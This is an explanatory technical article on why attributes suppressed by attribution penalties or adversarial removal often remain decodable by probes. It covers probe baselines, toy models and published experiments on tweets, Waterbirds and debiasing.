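# Suppressed features that stay linearly decodable from hidden layers

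## Encoded, decodable and used: three different claims

Neural networks often pick up properties of their input that their designers would rather keep out of the decision, such as the race of a text's author, the scenery behind a bird in a photograph, or a patient's sex in an X-ray. Several training methods aim to stop a network from using such a property, called the suppressed attribute. After this training, a simple classifier can often still read the attribute from the network's hidden layers, the stages of computation between input and output. Whether this means the training failed depends on what it was meant to change, because a network can hold information that doesn't affect its output.

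Waterbirds is a standard image test set in which the task is to tell land birds from water birds, and the background offers a shortcut. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 2,066 training birds in which every land bird appeared over land and every water bird over water, so either the bird or the background was enough to predict the label. After ordinary training on these images, the image network DINOv2 had an accuracy of 51.6% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background (its worst-group accuracy). The team then added an attribution penalty, a term in the training loss that penalizes the output's measured sensitivity to the background. Worst-group accuracy rose to between 93 and 97.7% across several versions of the penalty. Under three of those versions, the direction in the last hidden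 layer that had marked the background before training still detected it with an AUROC near 1.0 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect). The most accurate versions pushed the same detector towards chance, so such penalties often leave the background decodable, but not always.

### Encoder, readout and probe

Splitting a network in two at the hidden layer of interest shows how both results can hold for it. The encoder h is the part up to that layer, and it turns an input x into an activation h(x), a vector of numbers. The readout c is the part after the layer, and it turns the activation into the output, so ŷ = c(h(x)). Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) write the split this way in *Amnesic Probing*. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding makes the same split in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* and calls the halves the upstream and downstream systems. The split can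 be at any layer, so the readout may be one weighted sum or many layers deep.

A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict some property from a frozen network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method, which is among the most common ways of analysing language networks. The probe sits outside the network, so the network's readout never receives the probe's prediction.

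*Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) formally defines three claims that people often conflate. A layer encodes an attribute if the two share mutual information, meaning that knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the attribute, however complex the relationship between them. A family of probes decodes the attribute if at least one of them predicts it with an expected error below a chosen tolerance. A classifier uses the attribute if forcing it to one value rather than another changes the output distribution. Here, an attribute is linearly decodable if a linear probe predicts it above a stated baseline on held-out data, and a network uses an attribute, or relies on it, if changing the attribute alone would change the output.

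To say that a layer encodes a feature is a weak claim. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the word vectors in a language network such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Computation cannot add information about the input, and an encoder that sends different sentences to different vectors loses none. By that standard, almost every layer encodes almost everything that anyone could work out from the input.

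Linear decodability is a stronger claim than encoding because it also concerns format: a single weighted sum must be able to recover the attribute. Su and Zhang illustrate the difference with a layer that holds only M², where M is a normally distributed attribute with mean 0. The layer reveals the size of M but not its sign, so every probe must give the same answer for M and −M, and none can achieve a lower squared error than always guessing zero. Network layers also compute weighted sums, so the readout could recover a linearly decodable attribute with little computation. This is presumably why a successful linear probe seems like such strong evidence that the network uses the attribute.

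### What the two kinds of suppression constrain

An attribution penalty constrains how the output responds to chosen inputs or hidden directions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) introduced the original version, which shrinks the output's gradient at input features that an annotator has marked as irrelevant. Ross et al. chose to "preserve potentially misleading features but softly penalize their use". Adversarial removal constrains the encoder. A second network learns to predict the attribute from the activations, and the encoder learns to make that prediction fail.

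So the same probe result should be judged differently after each method. Adversarial removal is meant to make an attribute unreadable, so it has fallen short if a probe can still read the attribute. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports that a separate logistic-regression probe still recovered considerable signal after adversarial training had partly suppressed the attributes. An attribution penalty, however, can succeed completely even if the attribute stays readable. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé screener that may represent an applicant's gender as long as the score does not depend on it.

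Even careful work can mistake evidence that a feature is decodable for evidence that the network uses it. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, on data with race and sentiment balanced against each other. A second classifier could guess the author's race, as inferred from dialect and location, from the network's activations with 64.5% accuracy, where chance was 50%. Their abstract concludes that the decisions of such classifiers "likely condition on" demographic attributes. The probe result does not support that conclusion, because information about race in the activations may or may not reach the output. If the activations contained no such information, the output would contain none either, since the readout computes it from the activations alone. Two years later, Elazar took a stricter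 position, writing with Ravfogel and colleagues that probing offers "no evidence for or against the actual use" of the information.

The valid half of that argument shows that an activation with no trace of a feature guarantees an output with no trace of it, but this does not rule out use in the sense defined above. Suppose s and a are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and the layer holds only their product, which the readout passes on unchanged. No probe can recover s, because each value of the product occurs equally often with either value of s. The two groups defined by s therefore get identical results on average, yet flipping s while a stays fixed reverses the output for every individual. A single failed probe establishes even less because, as Su and Zhang point out, the probe may be too weak, or the sample too small, to find a trace that is there.

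Experimental evidence suggests that networks retain properties that don't help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, which involves deciding whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained one set of networks only on pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help distinguish the labels. A probe on these networks' activations still distinguished past from present tense with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for chance. Probes on networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs were at most two percentage points more accurate.

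Much of this signal seems to have come from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the team used random word vectors instead, in networks trained on the full variety of tenses, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%. The probe had a hidden layer of its own, so the figures measure decodability in general, not linear decodability. The experiment also made tense useless, which is slightly different from training a network to ignore it in its output, because a network trained only on past-tense verbs had no pressure either to use tense or to ignore it.

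In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same gap in neuroscience. Researchers can decode the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person will categorise it. For artificial networks, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes such unused content as "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never accesses. Decodable information can also go unused because the readout accesses it but cancels it.

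### Why zero sensitivity permits a readable feature

Write s for the attribute and y for a single number that the network outputs, such as the score of one class. The attribute reaches the output only through the activation, so the chain rule gives

∂y/∂s = ∇c(h) · ∂h/∂s.

The factor ∂h/∂s is the direction and rate at which the activation moves as the attribute changes. The readout gradient, ∇c(h), measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate of the activation. Their dot product is zero if the activation does not move, or if it moves at right angles to the readout gradient, however far. In the second case, a probe can still decode the attribute from the layer.

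Hidden layers usually have enough dimensions for the second solution. DINOv2's final activation in the Waterbirds experiment has 384 coordinates, and a score that is one weighted sum of them changes along a single direction and stays constant along the remaining 383. Fel and colleagues state that an affine readout, w·h + b, ignores an attribute that moves the activation along direction v exactly when w·v = 0, however widely the activations spread along v. They also show that when the readout is built from ReLU units (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero), a plain gradient penalty on a hidden direction sends no training signal to the encoder. The penalty therefore doesn't push the encoder to remove the attribute, though the task loss may still change the encoder.

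A gradient is a local measure, however, and most attributes of interest do not change by small steps. Suppose an output is tanh(10s), where s is either +1 or −1. The curve is so flat at both values that the gradient is below one ten-millionth, yet the output changes from almost −1 to almost +1 between them. A penalty on gradients at the training points would be almost zero for this network, despite its dependence on s. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that input gradients can be uninformatively small far from the decision boundary. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) addresses a related weakness by penalising the largest gradient within a small neighbourhood of each training point. For a two-valued attribute, the relevant measure is the full difference between the outputs at s = +1 and s = −1, with all else equal.

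### A toy model with a known answer

A network with two hidden units is enough to show a perfectly readable attribute with no effect on the output. Let a be the task signal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Let s be the attribute, independent of a, equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, so that it too has mean 0 and variance 1. The encoder produces

h = (a + s, s),

and the readout subtracts the second unit from the first:

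y = h₁ − h₂ = a.

For an input with a = 0.7, the activation is (1.7, 1) if s = +1 and (−0.3, −1) if s = −1. The output is 0.7 in both cases. As s changes, the activation moves along (1, 1). The readout gradient is (1, −1), so by the chain rule the output's derivative with respect to s is 1 − 1 = 0. Because the model is linear, the output also doesn't change over the full jump from s = −1 to s = +1.

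We can now fit a probe for s by least squares. The activation's covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its covariance with s is (1, 1). Multiplying the inverse of the matrix by this vector gives the probe weights (0, 1), so the probe uses only the second unit and recovers s exactly.

The activations move along (1, 1), which is also the difference-of-means direction (the mean activation with s = +1 minus the mean activation with s = −1). The probe reads along (0, 1), and the readout weighs the units by (1, −1). The relevant comparison for whether the model uses the attribute is between the readout and the difference-of-means direction, and their overlap is zero. Comparing the readout with the probe instead might wrongly suggest that the model uses the attribute, because the readout puts a weight of −1 on the unit that holds s.

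This arithmetic predates its use here. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) present it in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, with inputs in place of hidden units. One measurement contains a signal plus a disturbance, another contains the disturbance alone, and weights of 1 and −1 recover the signal. The disturbance is called a suppressor variable, which is confusing here because it helps the model remove noise and is not itself suppressed. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives a medical example in which the prevalence of a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model needs age to correct for the baseline. In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), sex has the same role because it shifts the normal level of a disease marker without affecting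 who falls ill.

Whether the blood-pressure model uses age depends on what "changing the attribute alone" means. Editing the age field in a patient's record without changing the blood pressure reading changes the prediction. If the same patient had been older, and the reading had shifted along with the baseline, the prediction would stay the same. The definition of use adopted above concerns this second kind of change, made at the source with all its consequences. In the toy model, that means changing s in both hidden units together. Flipping only the second unit turns (1.7, 1) into (1.7, −1), which is the activation for s = −1 and a = 2.7. The output becomes 2.7, but the edit has changed the task signal as well as the attribute. Tools that score the importance of each feature separately have this problem. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023)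 reports that, in practice, they do not distinguish a suppressor from a confounder, a feature that does vary with the label and that a model may exploit as a shortcut.

Suppose we keep the toy model's encoder but replace its readout with y = h₁, so that the output is a + s. This network uses the attribute, since flipping s changes every output by 2. Its activations are identical to those of the first network, so the best probe has the same weights and the same perfect score. No probe of these activations can tell the two networks apart, because they differ only in the readout.

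Showing that a model uses s takes a further test, one that involves the output. Hu and colleagues recommend removing or changing the information inside the network and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. Such tests can go wrong too. The two toy networks provide a check on them, since a sound test should detect use when the readout is h₁ and no use when it is h₁ − h₂.

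## Testing whether the attribute can still be read, and against what baseline

A probe score means little without a baseline. Suppose a probe predicts a suppressed attribute from a hidden layer with 80% accuracy. The layer may hold a clear trace of the attribute, but the same score would result if 80% of the examples had the attribute, or if the attribute matched the task label in 80% of cases and the layer held only task information. Most of the work in probing is telling these cases apart, and much of it happens before anyone trains a probe.

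### The procedure

The tester first freezes the network's weights, runs labelled examples through it and stores the activations at several layers. These should include any layer the suppression acted on and some later ones. Language models produce one activation per token at each layer, so the tester also has to pick a token position or average over all of them. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, studied language models answering yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They used the activation at the last token of the prompt, so they could compare what a probe could read there with the answer the model gave at the same point.

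The stored activations then go into three sets: one to train the probe, one for choices such as which layer to report, and one for the final score. Anything that recurs in the data should stay within one set. If a patient's X-rays were split across sets, a probe could predict the patient's sex from features specific to that patient rather than from any general sign of sex. Ding and Zhang kept each question in the same fold as its counterpart with cause and effect swapped. They chose the layer using only questions whose answers agreed with common sense, then measured accuracy on questions whose answers contradicted it.

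The attribute also needs balancing against the task label, so that each combination of the two has the same number of examples. Fel and colleagues could not do this with their Waterbirds training images because no land bird appeared over water, so they built separate validation and test sets. Each set had 256 other birds, with each bird shown over both backgrounds. For an attribute like an author's race, such pairs are harder to make, so researchers usually drop examples from the larger groups until the counts match.

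The tester trains the probe only at this point, usually with logistic regression. This fits weights w and a constant b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability of the attribute, where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probe's accuracy or AUROC on the held-out set needs an error bar. With 200 test examples, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 54% is not good evidence that the attribute can still be read.

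### The correlation floor

Balancing matters because task features can predict the attribute by themselves. Let κ be the share of examples in which a two-valued attribute agrees with a two-valued task label, with both values of each equally common. Suppose a layer holds only task information, which gives the correct label with probability q, and that its errors have nothing to do with the attribute. A probe that guesses the attribute from this label is right with probability

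κq + (1 − κ)(1 − q).

If κ is 0.8 and the task features are perfect, the probe scores 80% on an attribute that the layer does not represent. If the task features are right 90% of the time, it scores 74%. On balanced data κ is 0.5, so the formula gives 50% for any q. Elazar and Goldberg's 64.5% accuracy on race came from balanced data, so the sentiment label cannot explain it.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) observed this floor in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They used adversarial training to remove information about the presence of negation words from a language model that detects contradictions. The probe's accuracy on negation fell, but it stopped at a level that rose and fell with κ instead of reaching 50%. Successful removal would produce this result on such data, but so would some failures. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a layer with a noisy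 copy of the attribute, right four times out of five, would also score 80%. On unbalanced data, then, only a score clearly above κ is informative.

Kumar and colleagues suggest training the probe on examples that all have the same task label, which removes the correlation between label and attribute. But when κ is 0.8, 80% of the examples with a given label share one value of the attribute, so always guessing that value still gives 80% accuracy. The tester has to either balance the attribute values within that label or report AUROC, on which a constant guess scores 0.5.

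Balancing only the test set is not enough. Kumar and colleagues prove that, under certain geometric conditions, a probe trained to separate the two groups by the widest margin puts some weight on correlated task features even when the attribute's own features would be enough for a perfect score. On a balanced test set, such a probe can understate how much of the attribute remains. Balancing also controls only for the properties that researchers choose to balance. Race may correlate with a tweet's topic as well as its sentiment, and if only sentiment is balanced, the probe's accuracy could come from either race or topic.

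### Which probe to try, and in what order

Fel and colleagues propose a sequence of five probes, each keeping less of the detector that worked before training. The order matters because early failures often have harmless explanations.

| Probe | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The old linear probe, reused | The attribute still lies along its old direction | It may have moved to a new direction |
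| A new linear probe, same layer | Some weighted sum still recovers the attribute | Its form may now be nonlinear |
| A nonlinear probe, same layer | The layer still carries the information | The probe may be too weak or the sample too small |
| A probe at another layer | The information survives elsewhere in the network | Untested layers or token positions may hold it |
| A probe on a separate model | The input reveals the attribute | The labels may be poor, or the other model may miss it |

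One of the team's experiments shows why stopping at the first row is a mistake. They trained two language models to give fewer harmful answers, using a loss whose gradient passed through a probe for harmfulness. Within 50 updates, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64. A new linear probe at the same layer scored between 0.84 and 0.86, so almost all of the apparent loss came from a change in the direction that encoded harmfulness. After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC on one of the models was 0.30, well below chance. The probe tended to rank harmful answers below safe ones, so flipping its sign would have given 0.70.

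Switching from a linear to a nonlinear probe can make as large a difference. Fel and colleagues also applied LEACE at the ninth block of DINOv2 while the network continued to train. LEACE removes all linear information about an attribute with the least change to the activations. At that block, the old background detector had an AUROC of 0.44 and a new linear probe reached 0.59, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

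A layer with two units is enough to see how that happens. Let u be a normally distributed number with mean 0, let s be the attribute, equal to +1 or −1 independently of u, and let the activation be h = (u, su). Both groups have the same mean, (0, 0), and in that case the best weights for a logistic-regression probe are zero, so it can only guess. The product h₁h₂ equals su², however, and its sign gives s every time. The next layer can turn this into a linear code without multiplying anything. It needs only absolute values, each of which takes two ReLU units:

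|h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| = 2|u|s.

The search for the attribute should extend to later layers. A layer computes its activations from the layer before, so it cannot contain information about the input that the whole preceding layer lacked. If a probe fails at block 9 and another succeeds at block 11, either the first probe missed something or the information took a route it did not cover, such as another token's activation. It is more reassuring if the attribute is readable early and gone later, since the early layers affect the output only through the later ones.

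A probe on a separate model can confirm that the attribute was detectable but, as Fel and colleagues note, it does not show that the suppressed model encodes it.

### What each baseline rules out

The lowest baseline is the score from ignoring the activation and always guessing the more common value, which is 50% on balanced data. Shuffling the labels shows how far above that baseline a probe can score by chance. The tester randomly reassigns the attribute labels among the probe's training examples, retrains the probe, and repeats this many times. The number of repeats limits how small the p-value can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how word categories become readable as a language model trains, notes that with 20 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real score beats every shuffled one.

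Probes trained on shuffled labels must also go through the same selection as the real probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports a test of this kind on probes for correctness in medical question answering. Averaged over all layers, the shuffled probes had an AUROC of 0.488, close to the chance level of 0.5. But when the best layer was selected for each combination of model and writing style, they scored as high as 0.622. The real probes scored between 0.710 and 0.770, which is still above that baseline, but a best-layer AUROC of 0.60 would not be.

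Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a baseline that reveals whether a probe relies on memory. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language network. For the control task, they gave every distinct word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising individual words and recalling their tags. Shuffling labels one example at a time can't reveal reliance on memory, because memorised noise is useless on new examples. The difference between real and control accuracy is called selectivity.

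On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The larger probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real task but much more able to memorise. Reducing its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its accuracy on the real task and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Dropout, the most common way to restrain a probe, did not reliably improve selectivity. These results are a good reason to try a linear probe first, and to ask for a control score whenever a nonlinear probe succeeds.

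*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents control tasks as the answer to overpowered probes, but it describes them as giving random labels to inputs and omits the detail that makes them work, which is that the same word must always get the same label. Selectivity also has problems. Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops substantially on a network with random weights, so it must also depend on the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* objects that a lookup table with no learned parameters could solve the control task for every word it had seen before. Where the data allow it, a cleaner solution is to keep items that appear in the training set out of the test set. Ravichander and colleagues did this with the words that their probes had to classify,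 so memorising those words could not help the probes.

The probe may also succeed by using some trivial property of the input. *Learning to Read Out* therefore compares its probes with one that sees only surface properties such as a token's length, frequency and capitalisation. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, likewise requires a comparison with the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the two sets of questions. For race in tweets, the equivalent would be a classifier that sees only word counts.

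The remaining baselines test where the information came from. An untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights shows how much of the probe's score is due to the input and the architecture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe could predict the sentiment of film reviews from a BERT network with random weights. It argues that a probe's score should have to exceed the score obtained from randomised networks, as well as chance.

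In some cases, comparing against an untrained network removes nearly the whole effect. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested linear probes on a network trained to generate promising molecules. Probes on an untrained copy scored within 0.036 of those on the trained network for every chemical property tested. On drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had clearly changed something that the probes did not detect.

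Despite such a tie, the attribute is still readable, and later layers could still use it. The tie rules out only the claim that training put the attribute there. Two other comparisons are usually more informative for someone checking a suppressed model. The pretrained starting point shows whether the attribute was already present before task training. A twin of the model, trained on the same data from the same starting point but without the suppression, shows how much the suppression removed. If all three models score about 85%, the suppression has not changed how readable the attribute is, whatever it did to the output.

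### Why unused information persists

The tense experiment by Ravichander and colleagues, described above, used several of these controls together. A probe could read tense with about 80% accuracy whether or not tense had varied in training, and the results were similar for subject number and object number. In networks that had seen only singular subjects, probes told singular from plural subjects with 76 to 80% accuracy, and for objects the accuracy was 72 to 75%. Probe accuracy was at most 2.6 points higher for either property in comparison networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

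With random word vectors, the figure for tense had fallen to about 60%. The team then combined the two controls, training networks from random word vectors on data in which tense never varied. A probe still decoded tense with 61 to 63% accuracy, compared with 61 to 64% for the comparison networks. The probe was tested on verbs it had not seen in training, and random vectors do not make past-tense verbs resemble one another, so the remaining signal probably came from other words in the sentences or from whatever the networks had learned about words from the main task.

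Real sentences could not settle such questions, so the team also built an artificial task. Each input was a pair of strings made of the letters a and b, and the network had to judge whether both began with the same letter. In a random half of the strings, the researchers then inserted a c at a random place after the first letter, so it had no bearing on the answer. A recurrent network with 200 hidden units learned the task perfectly, and a probe on its final state could tell whether a string contained a c with 90.3% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

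Across networks of 10 to 600 hidden units, the smaller ones solved the task just as well but retained less information about the attribute. Larger probes did not consistently recover more of it. Networks with spare capacity seem to encode irrelevant details too, which Ravichander and colleagues call incidental encoding.

Suppressed features stay decodable partly because they can be decoded before training starts. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) found that passing images of handwritten digits through the random layers of an untrained network cut a linear probe's error from 8% to 2%. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) used images of a large letter drawn with many copies of a small one. A linear probe on the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network could identify either letter with over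 60% accuracy, where chance was 4.3%.

Training on a task then has little reason to clear such information out. Consider a network with a linear encoder, h = Wx, and a linear readout, ŷ = w·h. The effect of an input attribute s on the activation is one column of W. Adapting a gradient that Fel and colleagues derive for a similar network, one training step changes that column by

−η E[δs] w,

where η is the step size, E is the average over the training data, and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. The change is always parallel to w, the direction that the readout already uses. Any part of the column at right angles to w stays as it was, and since the readout ignores that part, it does no harm to the task. The size of the change depends on how the attribute correlates with the network's errors, and it drops to zero once they are unrelated. The readout direction shifts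 during training, so more of the column can change over many steps, and weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, would also wear it down. Neither pushes specifically against the attribute.

Researchers had disagreed about whether training suppresses irrelevant features or leaves them alone, and in experiments by Hermann and Lampinen it did some of both. They trained networks to classify images by shape, texture or colour, with the three varying independently. The two features that a network did not need generally became harder to decode than in the untrained network, and harder still in later layers, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance.

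How much of a feature survives also depends on how hard it is to compute. In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained small networks on strings of 32 binary digits. One half of each string contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract, and the other half contained a difficult one, which required combining digits nonlinearly. The easy feature was fairly readable from the last hidden layer even when it had no relation to the label, but the difficult one was reliably readable only when a separate test showed that the network was using it.

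Decoding an attribute that is easy to read from the input, such as background colour, is weak evidence that the attribute was useful in training. Decoding one that takes several steps to compute is a stronger hint, at least in a network trained from scratch. In a pretrained network, even that is weak evidence unless the attribute was harder to decode before fine-tuning, because the network may have learned to compute it during pretraining for some other purpose.

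## What adversarial removal and debiasing leave behind

Ordinary training leaves unused information in a network because it doesn't specifically penalize it. Adversarial removal adds a penalty by rewarding the encoder for making the attribute unreadable, but in many published tests some probe could still recover the attribute afterwards.

### The objective and the gradient-reversal layer

The method trains a third network, the adversary, alongside the encoder h and the readout c. The adversary tries to predict the attribute s from the activation while the readout predicts the task label y. Elazar and Goldberg set the two goals against each other. With L as the cross-entropy loss,

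- the adversary minimises L(adv(h(x)), s);
- the encoder and readout minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(adv(h(x)), s).

The number λ sets the weight of the removal goal. The second term doesn't depend on the readout, so the readout learns only the task.

A gradient-reversal layer lets a single pass of backpropagation serve both goals. Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky introduced it in 2015 to make examples from different datasets hard to tell apart. It sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no weights of its own. Each training step goes as follows:

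1. The encoder computes activations for a batch of inputs, and the readout predicts the task labels.
2. The reversal layer passes the same activations to the adversary unchanged, and the adversary predicts the attribute.
3. The adversary's weights follow the gradient of its loss in the usual direction, so it gets better at reading the attribute.
4. On the way back to the encoder, the reversal layer multiplies that gradient by −λ. The encoder's weights therefore move in a direction that helps the readout and hurts the adversary.

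After training, Elazar and Goldberg freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attribute from the encoder's activations. They say the attribute has *leaked* if such a classifier beats chance, and is *guarded* if nobody can train one that does. An experiment can therefore prove that an attribute has leaked, but not that it is guarded. Their attacker has a hidden layer, so a leaked attribute might not be linearly decodable.

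### The 2018 experiment on tweets

Their encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word, and they used its final state as the activation. The training set for race had 166,000 tweets, with each combination of race and task label equally common.

After 50 passes through the data, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy, so removal seemed complete. But an attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets as the adversary, reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test tweets, the standard error is half a percentage point, so the gap is not due to chance. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%, compared with 64.5% without any removal.

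The team repeated the test with a second task, predicting whether a tweet mentions another user, and with the tweet author's gender and age as attributes. The adversary's accuracy ended near 50% every time.

| Task and attribute | Attacker, no removal | Attacker, after removal | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
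| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

Adversarial removal more than halved the attacker's lead over chance for race under the sentiment task, but for gender it reduced the lead only from 10.1 points to 8.5.

Strengthening the adversary helped in only some cases. Widening its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not lower the attacker's accuracy on race under the sentiment task. For age, the attacker's accuracy was 60.2% with a 5,000-unit adversary, slightly higher than with no removal. Raising λ to 5 stopped the network from learning sentiment. Training five adversaries at once gave the best result for race, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but the main task failed to train with ten.

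To find the source of the leak, Elazar and Goldberg combined the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent part of another. Most of the leak came from the recurrent part. Word vectors contributed too, perhaps through rare words. Tweets for which the attackers consistently predicted the author's race correctly contained rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly, and a rare word's vector gets few updates during training.

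### Why a beaten adversary proves little

The adversary's final score describes one classifier at one moment in a contest. A layer with a single unit shows how misleading that can be. Let s be +1 or −1 with equal probability, let the activation be h = ms, and let the adversary estimate the probability that s = +1 as σ(vh). The encoder controls m and the adversary controls v. The adversary's loss is log(1 + e^(−vm)) on every example, so with λ = 1, no task loss and very small steps, the two weights change at the rates

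dv/dt = mσ(−vm) and dm/dt = −vσ(−vm).

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by m and adding the results gives zero, so v² + m² is constant and the two weights move around a circle without settling. The adversary is always right when v and m have the same sign, always wrong when they have opposite signs, and at chance when v is zero. At that point m is largest in magnitude, so the attribute is easiest to read, and a new probe would recover it perfectly.

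Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PASS*, prove a general version of this point. Adversarial methods use the adversary's loss to estimate how much information about the attribute remains. The true amount exceeds the estimate by the average divergence between the correct probabilities for s and the adversary's. A divergence can't be negative, so the estimate is only a lower bound. In the one-unit example, when v = 0, the estimate is zero bits but the true amount is one bit.

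They also tested six adversarial methods that alter phone motion-sensor data to conceal the user's gender and identity. These methods edit the data rather than a hidden layer, but they are also trained against an adversary. They scored each classifier on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value and 100% is the accuracy on unaltered data. The methods' own adversaries scored between 0 and 18.2% on gender, while newly trained classifiers scored between 56.0 and 65.7%.

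Giving the adversary more training, which should help if it is simply too slow, did not solve the problem in two studies. Elazar and Goldberg tried resetting it at intervals and letting it train alone before updating the encoder, but neither improved on their other methods. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* describes training on mouse gene-activity data with five adversary updates for every two adversarial updates of the encoder. The attributes still leaked, although the probe's accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight rose. One explanation in that paper is that an attribute may correlate with the target, so removing every trace of it would hurt performance on the task.

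Elazar and Goldberg trained attackers on 90% of the tweets used in the adversarial training and tested them on the other 10%. The attackers still predicted race with 62.2% accuracy, so overfitting doesn't explain why race remained decodable. A weak adversary architecture doesn't explain it either, since the attackers had the same architecture.

### Cases where removal comes close

Some later methods have brought new probes close to chance. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) added a small network, the scrubber, between a BERT encoder and the readout. Its main loss trains the encoder and scrubber to make the adversary uncertain rather than wrong. If an adversary is always wrong about a two-valued attribute, anyone can recover the attribute perfectly by reversing its answers. This happened when the team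 tried a second loss that penalised correct predictions, so they used that loss only where the attribute had three values.

They scored new probes by F1, which combines precision and recall, with 50 as the random baseline for two-valued attributes. On Twitter data, adding an adversary lowered the score for gender from 68.6 to 48.6 and for age from 59.0 to 50.5, with almost no loss on the mention task. Race was harder to remove. Its score fell from 81.7 to 58.2 but stayed 8.2 points above chance.

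Their proof that the method converges without a leak assumes an adversary that reads the attribute as well as possible, and the 2018 experiment shows why that assumption is unsafe. The results also depended on whether training targeted one attribute or both. On a smaller set of tweets labeled for age and gender, training against age alone left the score for age at 61.5. Training against both attributes brought age down to 53.8 and gender to 54.4.

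*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also reports near-chance linear decoding after gradient reversal. When λ was 25, a linear probe for the sensitive attribute had an AUROC of only 0.542. Little linear signal remained, but the attribute could still be encoded nonlinearly.

The location of the probe matters as much as its type. In the scrubber experiment, probes predicted race with an F1 of 58.2 after the scrubber but 69.7 at the encoder's output just before it. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, found a similar gap within one layer of a language model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital stays and used gradient reversal to remove the patient's recorded race from the final block's activation at the last token of the prompt. New probes on that vector, choosing among five equally common groups, scored close to the 20% expected by chance. Probes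 on the average of the same block's activations over all the prompt's tokens predicted race much more accurately. The adversary received only the last token's vector, so training penalised race information only there.

An attribute can also stay decodable when a method edits only some of a vector's coordinates. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines SFID, a debiasing method that replaces the coordinates most informative about an attribute. Replacing 100 coordinates of face embeddings lowered a linear probe's accuracy on race, gender and age by less than 1%, because the remaining coordinates held nearly all of the same information.

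### When the loss prefers an encoder that keeps the attribute

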